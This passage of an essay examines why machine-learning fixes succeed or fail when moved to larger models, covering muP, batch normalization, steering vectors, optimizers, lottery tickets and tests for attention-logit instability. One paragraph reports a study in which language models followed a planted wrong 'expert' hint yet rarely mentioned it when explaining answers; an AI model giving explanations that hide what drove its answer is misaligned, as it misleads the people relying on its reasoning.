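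Other groups have reached similar conclusions about the theory but disagree on what should replace it. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, also found that training soon leaves the early phase that muP describes and that transfer suffers as a result. But they recommend increasing $\lambda$ with the square root of width, which multiplies it by 4 for a network 16 times wider, while independent scaling multiplies it by 16. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) keeps an alignment assumption but weakens it. For the networks in that paper, measurements fit an assumption halfway between full alignment and none, so a network 16 times wider needs its hidden-layer learning rate divided by 8 instead of 16.

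The most substantial reply so far comes from Kalra and Barkeshli. They found four differences between muP and the standard way of setting up a transformer, and tested all 16 combinations at widths from 128 to 2,048. Nearly all of muP's advantage came from one difference, a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. With that rate raised, the standard setup transferred about as well as muP, and lowering it in muP brought back the instability. They also object to giving weight decay the main credit, because their most stable setups transferred reliably without it and adding it did not fix the unstable ones.

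This conflicts with Kosson and colleagues less than it seems to. All 16 combinations that Kalra and Barkeshli compared divided the hidden layers' learning rate by width and used independent weight decay scaling, so they can't show whether either choice is right. Kosson and colleagues kept the embedding layer's learning rate the same at every width, so they couldn't have discovered how much it matters. The reliable transfers without weight decay are harder to reconcile, because Kosson and colleagues saw the best rate drift fourfold in that case. Part of the reason may be that Kalra and Barkeshli's runs were half as long, with one random seed per setting. Kalra and Barkeshli also found that keeping $\eta\lambda$ constant made transfer less robust when the training data grew in proportion to the model, so independent scaling may not be the best rule either.

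Two other papers from 2026 found that weight decay made little difference, but their runs were too short to show whether it matters in the longer runs that Kosson and colleagues studied. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* reports no significant benefit from it after 2,000 steps. Seo and colleagues removed it in runs of the same length, and the loss changed by at most 0.4%. They note that weight decay needs more steps than that to take effect in their networks.

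Seo and colleagues found another success that the theory can't explain. They trained hybrid networks that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text. State-space layers break the mathematical conditions for muP, so the theory doesn't guarantee that it will work on them. The networks also failed the standard check for muP, which compares the size of the signals inside networks of different widths after a few training steps. Even so, the same base learning rate was best at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024 in all seven designs they compared, though they tried rates about three times apart and could have missed a small drift. Because the theory doesn't cover these networks, this success doesn't confirm it. A version of muP with special rules for state-space layers did worse, and its best rate changed with width in every design that contained such layers.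 That failure doesn't refute the theory behind the special rules, because other researchers had derived them for infinitely wide networks with a somewhat different kind of state-space layer.

### Batch normalization, an older case

Researchers had already seen a popular technique remain in use after its explanation failed. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which adjusts the values inside a network so that each has a mean of zero and a variance of one across a batch of examples. The network can then rescale and shift these values by learned amounts. Batch normalization made training faster and more stable, and within a few years most networks used it.

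Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization works because it reduces *internal covariate shift*, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as the layers before it learn. Holding the mean and variance steady was supposed to give each layer a more stable problem to solve.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization works by keeping the distributions of layer inputs stable. They trained an image-recognition network with batch normalization and added random noise straight after each normalization step. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than one, and both changed at every training step. If the explanation were right, the noise should have removed the benefit of batch normalization. The noisy network trained almost exactly as well as the batch-normalized network without noise,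 and much better than a network with no normalization, although its layer inputs were less stable than those of both other networks. The same noise stopped the network without normalization from training at all.

This experiment tested an explanation by restoring the supposed cause while leaving the fix in place. It did not test transfer, because the networks were all the same size.

A defender of the 2015 explanation might say that the next normalization step removed much of the added shift before it did harm. The failure of the plain network even suggests that shift is harmful when nothing corrects it. A second result from Santurkar and colleagues is harder to answer this way. They measured how much a layer's gradient changed once the earlier layers had been updated, which is closer to the problem Ioffe and Szegedy had in mind. Networks with batch normalization trained far better even though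 they often had more shift by this measure. In a simplified network of 25 linear layers, the plain version had almost no shift, while with normalization the gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated.

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" argues that batch normalization helps by making the loss smoother, so that a gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less along a step in a normalized network than in one without batch normalization. Other kinds of normalization that didn't stabilize the distributions of layer inputs also smoothed the loss and improved training about as much.

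The smoothness explanation has some mathematical support. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) includes a result showing that batch normalization can greatly reduce how sharply the loss responds to a layer's values, but only under certain conditions. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another possible explanation from work on residual networks, in which signals can skip layers. In these networks, batch normalization seems to help by favouring the shorter paths early in training. Eight years after the technique became a success, researchers were still trying to separate the effect of the normalization from that of the learned rescaling (*An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm*, 2023).

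## How often transfers fail, and what the failures turned out to mean

muP and batch normalization kept working although the explanations for them were wrong. Judging by those two cases, fixes transfer easily and a success means little. But both are techniques that became standard, and nobody writes the history of the ones that didn't. A few groups have measured how often transfers succeed, and their rates run from 20% to about 80%, partly because each group counted something different as a success.

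### Steering methods on new models

*Steering* a language model means changing its output by altering its internal values while it runs, without retraining it. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods that their inventors had tried on only a handful of models.

Two of the methods replace worked examples. If a prompt lists five countries with their capitals and then names a sixth country, a model will usually answer with its capital. The idea behind both methods is that the model condenses the examples into a list of numbers, a vector $v$, that represents the task. Researchers extract $v$ from a run with examples and insert it into a run without them, which changes the model's internal state $h$ at one layer to

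$$h_{\text{new}} = \alpha h + \lambda v.$$

A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, which researchers add to the existing state ($\alpha = 1$). A *task vector* is a copy of a layer's whole state, which replaces the existing one ($\alpha = 0$). If either method works, the model does about as well without examples as it normally does with them.

Da Silva and colleagues tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks such as finding antonyms and translating words. The table shows how many model-task combinations exceeded a given share of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples.

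| Method | Past 50% | Past 75% | Past 90% | Past 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors transferred in one case out of five by the 90% standard and in nearly half by the 50% standard, so even a single method's transfer rate depends on the standard used.

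Searching for a better strength $\lambda$ and a better number of heads raised the 90% figure from 20% to 52%. So 32 of every 80 failures came from the settings, though this count is optimistic because the researchers kept the best score for each combination. Some of the repaired failures, however, are evidence against the explanation that a small number of heads carry the task. When a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was asked to name capitals, the vector did nothing useful until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model.

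The third method, DoLa, compares a model's predictions at its last layer with those at an earlier layer, on the theory that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. The original results covered only the Llama 1 family. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 model from 26% to 32%. Across ten models, the same accuracy measure rose in two, stayed the same in five and fell in three. Da Silva and colleagues then tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers and found that both rose sharply at the same layer. The earlier layers therefore gave DoLa little information about which answer was right.

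They could not explain why the other two methods worked on some models and not on others. They compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features, and found no pattern. Size does not seem to have been the obstacle, since task vectors worked decently on all seven models they tried that had at least 13 billion parameters. These rates mostly measure how often a method works on a different family of models, so they are only a rough guide to moving it from a small model to a large one.

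### Faster training and better data

Two other lines of work do compare small models with larger ones. One concerns optimizers, or training algorithms. AdamW is the usual choice, but papers regularly claim that a new optimizer reaches the same loss twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They estimated that AdamW would need about 1.4 times as much data to match the loss of the best alternatives in the smallest models, and about 1.1 times as much in the largest. From a curve fitted to 16 runs, they predicted that Muon, one of the best alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but they didn't train a model that large.

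At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon still beat AdamW, but its advantage had shrunk. Whether the transfer succeeded therefore depends on whether the prediction was that Muon would win or that it would keep its full advantage. An engineer might call it a failure in either case, because the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, while the one trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%.

Many of the larger speed-ups had never existed in small models either. Many optimizer papers had used the same recipe for training a 100-million-parameter model as their baseline. Wen and colleagues tuned only its learning rate and made AdamW itself up to twice as fast. If a new optimizer beats an untuned AdamW by a factor of two and the advantage then disappears in a larger model, the small-model claim was already false, and we learn nothing about the larger model from the failure.

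Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the rest of the decline. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by rules that build on muP, the advantage of Muon and two related optimizers stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it vanished quickly with the wrong rules. They suspect that badly chosen settings in the larger models explain why studies disagree, though this is only a hypothesis because the studies differ in other ways too.

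This is plausible. Wen and colleagues used a fitted formula to choose their settings at 1.2 billion parameters, and checked the formula by running a full search at that size for AdamW. If the formula suited Muon slightly less well than AdamW, Muon's advantage would have seemed to shrink. Small errors matter a lot here because a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in the estimated amount of computation, as Qiu and colleagues point out.

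The other line of work concerns training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often the dataset that produces the better small model also produces the better large one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset at 1 billion for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It was therefore wrong for about 60 of the 300 pairs. The rate depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models were enough to predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance unless they came from partly trained copies of the large models.

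Magnusson and colleagues could count the wrong choices because they also trained large models on the datasets that lost in the small experiments. Developers normally train one large model, on the dataset that won. If that model turns out well, they consider the small experiment a success and never learn whether another dataset would have been better.

### What the rates imply

If a team starts at even odds on its explanation, the condition $s_1 + s_0 > 1$ is met when the overall success rate is above 50%, and a failure is then stronger evidence than a success.

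An 80% transfer rate could come from a 95% chance of success if the explanation is true and a 65% chance if it is false. A failure would then count against the explanation by a factor of 7, while a success would favor it by a factor of only about 1.5. A 20% rate could come from chances of 35% and 5%, in which case a success would favor the explanation by a factor of 7 and a failure would count against it by only about 1.5. So the falsificationist view that a failure is more informative than a success holds for interventions that usually transfer, but not for those that usually don't. The measured rates include both kinds.

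The overall success rate does not show how informative a success or a failure is. If the rate is 20%, the chance of success could be 20% whether or not the explanation is true, and the team would then learn nothing about the explanation from either result.

These rates also may not apply to tests of explanations. Choosing between datasets doesn't involve an explanation, so the 80% in *DataDecide* is not an estimate of $s_1$ or $s_0$. Someone who wants a practical trick to work will keep changing the settings until it does, as in the search that raised function vectors from 20% to 52%. But a team testing an explanation has to say beforehand which settings count, or its success proves very little. The team can also change the rate by choosing a narrower fix or checking its setup more carefully.

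A published rate is still a better starting point than a guess, provided the intervention is similar and success is defined the same way. But it can't show how many failures came from a wrong explanation. Finding that out requires investigating individual failures, and one of the best investigations concerns a method for shrinking networks.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Engineers can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, if they train it a little more afterwards. This is called *pruning*. But if they take the pruned structure, give it new random weights and train it from the beginning, it usually does worse than the full network. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that the starting weights made the difference. Their method, *iterative magnitude pruning*, goes like this:

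1. Give a network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network fully.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their starting values.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and repeat until few weights are left.

In small image-recognition networks, the subnetwork that remained could train to the same accuracy as the full network. Such a subnetwork is called *matching*. Frankle and Carbin concluded that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that could have reached the full network's accuracy if trained alone, because its starting weights happen to suit it. They called this the *lottery ticket hypothesis* and the subnetwork a *winning ticket*. The practical hope was that people might one day find the winning ticket before training and train only that subnetwork.

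When other groups then tried the method on larger networks, it failed. The accuracies below are from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020). The subnetworks kept 3.5% of the weights in LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits, and 30% in ResNet-50, which classifies photographs from ImageNet.

| | LeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 98.3% | 76.1% |
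| Subnetwork from magnitude pruning | 98.2% | 73.7% |
| Same subnetwork, new random weights | 97.5% | 73.4% |
| Randomly pruned subnetwork | 96.7% | 73.1% |

In ResNet-50, the subnetwork scored 2.4 points below the full network and was hardly better than one pruned at random. Neither its structure nor its starting weights seemed to help much.

The method also failed on ResNet-20, which fell 3.2 points short even though it is about the same size as LeNet (274,000 parameters to LeNet's 266,000). The important difference had to be something other than size, such as ResNet-20's many more layers or its harder task. The procedure may also have been at fault, because the researchers saved computing time by pruning ResNet-50 all at once instead of in rounds.

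### Tracing the failure to noise

Frankle and Carbin had already found that lowering the learning rate or adding warmup made the method work on some of the deeper networks, but nobody knew why. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the 2020 paper, criticized these changes as brittle and lacking any principled justification.

The 2020 paper traces the failures to noise. A network sees its training examples in random order, often with random alterations such as cropping, so two runs from the same starting weights end with different weights. To measure how much this matters, the researchers made two copies of a network, trained them with different noise and then blended the results. If the copies end with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, and $\mathcal{E}(W)$ is the error of a network with weights $W$, then

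$$\text{instability} = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) \;-\; \frac{\mathcal{E}(W_1) + \mathcal{E}(W_2)}{2}.$$

If both runs ended in the same region of good solutions, every blend of the two is also good and the instability is close to zero. A blend halfway between runs that ended in different regions may do no better than random guessing. The researchers called a network stable if its instability was below 2%.

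The heavily pruned subnetworks that the method produced were matching exactly when they were stable. LeNet's subnetworks were stable, while those of ResNet-20, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 were unstable under standard training. A lower learning rate or a long warmup made the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks both stable and matching.

The ResNet-20 result is less impressive than it sounds because the gap closed largely through a drop in the full network's accuracy, from 91.7% at the standard learning rate to 88.8% at the lower one. The subnetwork reached 89.0% at the lower rate. VGG-16 with warmup is a better example. A subnetwork with 1.5% of the weights improved from 90.9% to 93.2%, while the full network lost only 0.3 points, from 93.7% to 93.4%.

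Since warmup acts only at the start of training, the researchers suspected that noise does most of its harm there. If so, a subnetwork should do better starting from weights that have already been through the early phase. They changed step 4 of the method to reset the surviving weights to their values from slightly after the start of training, which they called *rewinding*. ResNet-50 trains for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, and its subnetwork became stable when rewound to epoch 5. At about the same point, it began to match the full network. For Inception-v3 this happened around epoch 6.

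Rewinding is a stronger test than lowering the learning rate, because it doesn't change the training settings and because the researchers derived it from their explanation. It also worked while they were still pruning ResNet-50 all at once, so that procedure hadn't caused the failure. The head start that rewinding gives a subnetwork doesn't explain the result by itself, because randomly pruned subnetworks of ResNet-50 got the same head start and never matched the full network.

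Even so, Frankle and colleagues call instability only a "potential explanation". In their experiments, all the full networks except LeNet were unstable at the start of training but still reached full accuracy, so instability doesn't harm every network. Stability isn't enough for success either, since LeNet's randomly pruned subnetworks were nearly stable and still fell short. Noise must do more damage to a heavily pruned network, but measuring instability doesn't explain why.

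### What the failure refuted

Let $W_k$ be a network's weights after $k$ training steps, and let $m$ be a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep. According to the original hypothesis, the surviving starting weights, $m \odot W_0$, can train to full accuracy for some sparse mask. The revised version replaces $W_0$ with $W_k$, where $k$ is a small fraction of the total training steps.

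The failures refuted the claim that iterative magnitude pruning finds a good subnetwork from the starting weights of any network under ordinary training. They did not refute the original hypothesis, which claims only that such a subnetwork exists. They also weakened the practical hope of pruning before training, because pruning at epoch 5 is too late for that.

Popper might have disliked the revision, since a hypothesis that allows any small $k$ is harder to refute than one that requires $k = 0$. But the revision is still testable, because together with the claim about noise it predicts that rewinding will start to work at about the point where the subnetwork becomes stable, a point researchers can measure separately.

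The most valuable discovery was that even unpruned networks go through an early phase in which noise decides which region of solutions they end up in, after which the region is settled. For the full ResNet-50, this phase lasts for about the first 20% of training. LeNet is stable from the start by this measure, so repeating the success there could not have revealed the phase. The failure in larger networks gave researchers a reason to look for it, but wasn't enough to reveal it. People had known about the failures for some time before Frankle and colleagues measured how they differed from the successes.

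### Why winning tickets win

If noise is the problem, other ways of reducing it should also work. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) trained ResNet-20 with larger batches, so that each step averaged over more examples and their random order mattered less. With 128 examples per batch, the surviving starting weights were no better than new random ones. With 1,024 or more, the method found winning tickets without rewinding. They concluded that tickets probably exist in all networks and that failing to find them "is not proof of their absence".

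They describe this as a result about large networks, but they have little evidence from a large network. Repeating the full experiment on ResNet-50 would have taken more than 350 days on their hardware. They reduced its learning rate instead, which narrowed the gap from 2.4 points to 2.0 and lowered the full network's accuracy by 4 points.

So the existence claim had survived, and in ResNet-20 it had even regained its original form. Yet Maene and colleagues came to doubt what people had inferred from it. Utku Evci and others had suggested that a winning ticket doesn't start with lucky weights at all. It simply finds its way back to roughly the solution that the full network had already reached. To test this, Maene and colleagues trained tickets with a penalty for returning to earlier solutions:

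$$J = \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos^2(\theta, \theta_i).$$

$\theta$ stands for the current weights, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_n$ are the solutions from earlier rounds of pruning, and the cosine measures how closely two sets of weights point in the same direction. With the penalty, the method no longer found winning tickets. Subnetworks with new random weights did just as well as before, so the penalty had not simply made training harder. Reversing the penalty's sign pulled the weights towards earlier solutions. The method then found tickets even with small, noisy batches, although they were not as good as those from rewinding.

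If this is right, nobody can make a winning ticket without first training the full network, because the ticket depends on the solution that network found. The penalty had the same effect on LeNet. The original success was therefore never good evidence that people could train small networks from scratch, although that possibility was the most exciting thing about it. The LeNet measurements were sound, but researchers worked out what they meant only after the method failed elsewhere.

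Maene and colleagues restrict their conclusion to tickets from iterative magnitude pruning, since another method might find tickets that don't depend on an earlier solution. They also mention that Chen and colleagues found winning tickets in BERT, a language model, without rewinding. Maene and colleagues suggest that optimizers such as Adam, which Chen and colleagues used, may keep training stable because people usually run them at much lower learning rates.

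### Untuned small models

When a transfer fails, people tend to suspect the settings of the large model, which nobody could afford to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the small models are often the ones with the bad settings. They studied *scaling laws*, which are formulas for predicting a model's loss from its size. A common one is

$$L(p, d) = E + \frac{A}{p^{a}} + \frac{B}{d^{b}},$$

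where $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ is the amount of data, and $E$ is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Earlier work had found such formulas unreliable when researchers fitted them to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters.

Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on larger ones, up to 268 million. They varied how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each size:

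- With 4 combinations, there was no visible pattern to fit.
- With 16, the best runs were still too erratic for a reliable estimate.
- With 64, the pattern was clear but its predictions were imprecise.
- With 256, the predictions were accurate.

Few people try 256 combinations, though at 4 million parameters each run takes less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

Small models need such a long search because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues also estimated $\gamma$, the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter near the best setting, and found that it fell towards one as models grew. In theory, the expected gap between the best of $M$ random runs and the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion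 to $M^{-2/\gamma}$. Four times as many runs would therefore halve the gap if four hyperparameters matter, and reduce it to a sixteenth if only one does.

This suggests how a worthless fix can fail in a misleading way. Suppose a team trains its small model with too high a learning rate, and the fix happens to make each training update smaller. The small model improves, but the large model doesn't, because it tolerates a wider range of learning rates. The team might conclude that the mechanism it was studying exists only in small models, even though it never found a mechanism. Searching longer for good small-model settings would have exposed the mistake and taken little compute.

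Bad settings can also affect results in large models. Qiu and colleagues saw an optimizer's whole advantage disappear at about a billion parameters when they scaled its settings by the wrong rule. The two findings are compatible because a setting can be good enough to train a model well but too poor for a fair comparison between optimizers that differ by a percent or two.

To show what careful tuning can achieve, Lourie and colleagues revisited the choice between two transformer designs. The original design (*post-norm*) normalizes values after each layer has added its output to the running total. The later one (*pre-norm*) normalizes the input to each layer instead, and the field took nearly three years to settle on it. Lourie and colleagues compared the two at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, using 1,151 runs for post-norm and 384 for pre-norm. By their own conversion rates,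 these runs together took about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters.

Pre-norm had the lower loss as models grew within this range, and it was much easier to tune. Beyond the range, pre-norm stays ahead if both designs are assumed to have the same irreducible error. If each is allowed its own, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually has the lower loss. The researchers chose pre-norm because the curves are most trustworthy near the data and because a design is of little use if nobody can find good settings for it. Their choice was sensible, but they knew the accepted answer before they began, so the comparison is weaker evidence for their method than a correct prediction about an open question would be.

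They acknowledge the method's limits. Even with thorough tuning, small differences between samples grow into large ones when researchers extend the curves far beyond the data, and estimates of the irreducible error vary widely. The method also covers only changes to the model, because it compares models by loss, assuming that two models with the same loss have about the same abilities. This holds only if both learned from the same data. Magnusson and colleagues, who did change the data, had to compare models on benchmark questions instead.

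## Designing a transfer test so that either result counts

Frankle and colleagues measured their networks' sensitivity to noise only after other groups had reported that the lottery ticket method failed on larger networks. A team that plans such a measurement before its large run can learn about its explanation of the fix from either a success or a failure.

### The manipulation check

In a *manipulation check*, researchers measure whether an intervention changed the mechanism they were aiming at, separately from whether the behaviour changed. Suppose a team is training a 100-billion-parameter language model and the loss diverges. The team believes that oversized attention logits are to blame, as they were in its small models, so it trains the model again with qk-layernorm. In both runs it records the largest attention logit in every head. The second run can end in four ways:

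| Attention logits | Training | What it means for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| stay small | stable | supported |
| stay small | diverges | oversized logits can't be all that sustains the divergence |
| grow anyway | stable | the fix works for another reason |
| grow anyway | diverges | not tested |

The team has to record the logits before any run diverges, because afterwards it couldn't tell whether large logits had caused the divergence or resulted from it. Wortsman and colleagues compared their models at step 2,000. Values from much earlier were uninformative, and by much later the unstable runs had already diverged.

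The check may look unnecessary, since normalization seems to limit the logits automatically. If it gives every query and key in a head the length $\sqrt{d_h}$, then

$$|z_{ij}| \le \frac{\sqrt{d_h}\cdot\sqrt{d_h}}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \sqrt{d_h},$$

which is about 11 for lists of 128 numbers. But many versions then multiply the normalized numbers by learned factors, called gains. If the gains on the queries and keys both reached 30, the limit would be back at about 10,000. A version that normalizes 32 heads together would also let a single head reach 32 times the limit for separate heads.

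### Working through the four outcomes

If the logits stay small and training is stable, the main remaining doubt is whether a side effect of qk-layernorm, rather than the small logits, is the reason. Once a model normalizes its queries, making a query longer changes nothing, so the gradient doesn't directly change its length. As the weights that produce the queries grow, an update of the same size changes their direction less, so they learn more slowly. Perhaps the large model diverged because those weights were changing too fast, and qk-layernorm helped by slowing them down.

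A small experiment shows that the effect on gradients can matter by itself. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, trained a 17.65-million-parameter language model that normalized queries as usual but treated their lengths as constants when computing gradients. This leaves the attention logits unchanged for any given weights, but the test loss still rose by 0.060 nats per token. For a single token, the altered gradient differs from the ordinary one only in how it changes the query's length, which normalization removes. But the same weights produce every token's query, so a change that only lengthens one query also changes the direction of others. When the model also had a learnable scale, the researchers found no clear difference in loss.

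They measured loss in a small model, not stability in a large one, but the team could borrow their method. If the large model also trains stably with the altered gradients, its stability doesn't depend on the removed part of the gradient.

If the logits stay small and training still diverges, the team can't blame a weak fix or a bug in the normalization, because it measured the logits directly. There may be a second cause. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied one in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* that resembles the garbled documents in the earlier made-up example. They found that putting random tokens into clean training text made models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters diverge, the larger ones more often. All their runs clipped the gradient at a length of 1, so clipping did not reliably prevent divergence, at least with AdamW and this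 much noise.

The researchers also found a way to tell whether a high learning rate or noisy data caused a divergence. At step 1,000, every run that later diverged because of a high learning rate had a largest attention logit above roughly 4,000. For noisy data, the threshold was only about 1,800. A reading of 2,500 in the team's original run, before it added qk-layernorm, would therefore point towards the data. The researchers trained without qk-layernorm, so it is still unknown whether qk-layernorm would have prevented the divergences caused by noise.

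Finding a second cause wouldn't rule out the first. The team could clean the data, then train once with qk-layernorm and once without it. If only the run with both changes is stable, both causes were real. If cleaning the data is enough alone, the logits probably weren't the problem.

A side effect can also make a successful fix look like a failure. According to Tao and colleagues, the length of a query controls how sharply attention focuses, and the length of a key controls how strongly a token attracts attention. Normalization suppresses both effects. If the team judged the fix by final loss, this side effect could hide a gain in stability, so the team should separately record whether training diverged.

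If the logits grow anyway and training is stable, the fix has worked, but not for the reason the team gave. Without the check, the team would have counted this result as support for its explanation. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model that makes predictions from tabular data, reports a similar case. Without QK-Norm, the learned factors that multiply the attention logits grew, and then the gradients and the loss jumped. In a run with QK-Norm and additional learned scales, the factors kept growing but the loss stayed nearly constant, and the gradients rose only later.

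That could mean that the growth was harmless by itself, that a breakdown had yet to happen, or that these factors, which the developers calculated from the model's parameters, were a poor guide to the logits. The developers evidently didn't trust the growth, since the released model has no learned gains in its QK-Norm.

If the logits grow and training diverges, the team has learned that its fix doesn't control the logits, but nothing about whether controlling them would help. *QK-Normed MLA* reports a stress test at a deliberately extreme learning rate in which a model with QK-Clip, the clipping method from Kimi K2, diverged at step 884. The largest logit had been growing rapidly beforehand, so the clipping had not limited it. Someone who saw only the loss might have missed this and concluded that limiting the logits doesn't prevent divergence. A model with normalization stayed stable in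 the same test.

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* describes a related case in which the logits kept growing under its first version of QK-Norm and the gradients eventually spiked. The developers then reproduced the instability in an ordinary baseline model trained with Muon, which showed that their new architecture wasn't needed to cause it. In the next comparison, they changed only the normalization.

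### Ruling out rival explanations

The manipulation check can't show whether small logits or something else about qk-layernorm kept the training stable. To find out, the team needs an intervention that should fail if a rival explanation is right. Lowering the learning rate would be a poor choice because it would shrink the logits but also help with most other kinds of instability.

It is better to test two interventions with different side effects. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists several alternatives to qk-layernorm, including soft-capping, which squeezes the logits, and $\sigma$Reparam, which restricts the weights. Soft-capping doesn't normalize the queries, so it doesn't slow their weights down the way qk-layernorm does. If the model trains stably with either soft-capping or qk-layernorm, small logits are the obvious common factor. If both keep the logits small but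 only qk-layernorm prevents the divergence, the team should look harder at qk-layernorm's side effects.

The team could also run a *sham intervention*, which copies the fix as closely as possible but leaves the mechanism alone, like a placebo pill. For example, they could normalize the values (the lists of numbers that attention passes from token to token) instead of the queries and keys. This adds a similar operation to the same layers without directly limiting the logits. If the sham also stabilizes training, perhaps any extra normalization would have worked. The team should still record the logits in that run, because normalizing the values might happen to keep the logits small, and then the run wouldn't be a valid sham.

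A real intervention can easily outperform a sham that differs too much from it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, though they rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their answers. To find out whether the models still used the hint while explaining themselves, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in their internal values that encoded which option the expert had named, and edited the values along that direction.

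In the most promising case, the edit had a clearly larger effect than an edit along a random direction with matching geometry, which would normally count as good evidence. But Eftekharizadeh also ran the whole procedure with the expert's choices scrambled, so that the resulting direction could not encode them. Editing along that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the apparent success came from the procedure. Eftekharizadeh recommends measuring the actual size of each edit, because two edits with the same nominal strength can change a network by different amounts.

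The team can also try to induce the behaviour. If oversized logits cause divergence, then forcing them up in a stable large model should make it diverge. That result would show that large logits are not just a symptom of another problem. Wortsman and colleagues did this in a model with 10 million parameters, but a large model might not respond the same way. Zhang, Garg and colleagues induced divergence with noisy data and included the necessary comparison. At each size they studied, they also trained 20 models on clean text with the same settings, and none diverged.

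Forcing a mechanism can give a misleading result, because common ways of editing a network's internal values often produce states that the network would never reach by itself (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*). Suppose the network's normal states fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal position of one state with the vertical position of another can produce a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, 41% farther out than any normal state. Such a state can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate usually dormant pathways, which may produce the predicted behaviour for an unrelated reason. The team should therefore raise the logits gradually and see whether training breaks down at about the same level as in the original run.

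### Finding where the fix stops working

If a fix works at 10 million parameters and fails at 100 billion, the two models differ in too many ways to examine them all. Testing models of intermediate size narrows the search. If the benefit shrinks steadily with size, that suggests the fix is getting too weak, as the penalty did when it averaged over more heads. If the benefit disappears between two neighbouring sizes, the team can compare those two models in detail, starting with whether they run the same code.

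These models also take little enough compute to train several times. If training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model a tenth of the size takes about a hundredth of the compute to train, so ten such runs use about a tenth of the compute of one large run.

Model size also depends on both width and depth. Zhang, Garg and colleagues widened a 10-layer model from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters, and its sensitivity to noisy data changed little. When they increased depth from 5 layers to 35 at a fixed width, divergence became far more common, although the deepest model had only 2.5 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues found that sensitivity to the learning rate rose faster with depth than with width. A team that always scales width and depth together could find where its fix fails without knowing which of the two was responsible.

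At each size, the team has to tune the models with and without the fix equally, because unequal tuning can make a useless fix look good or a good one look useless. Both versions need the same number of tuning attempts, over either the same range of learning rates or ranges that each include the best rate for that version. If the large model is too expensive to tune, the team can extrapolate its best rate from the intermediate sizes, as long as it does so separately for each version.

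### Writing down what would count as failure

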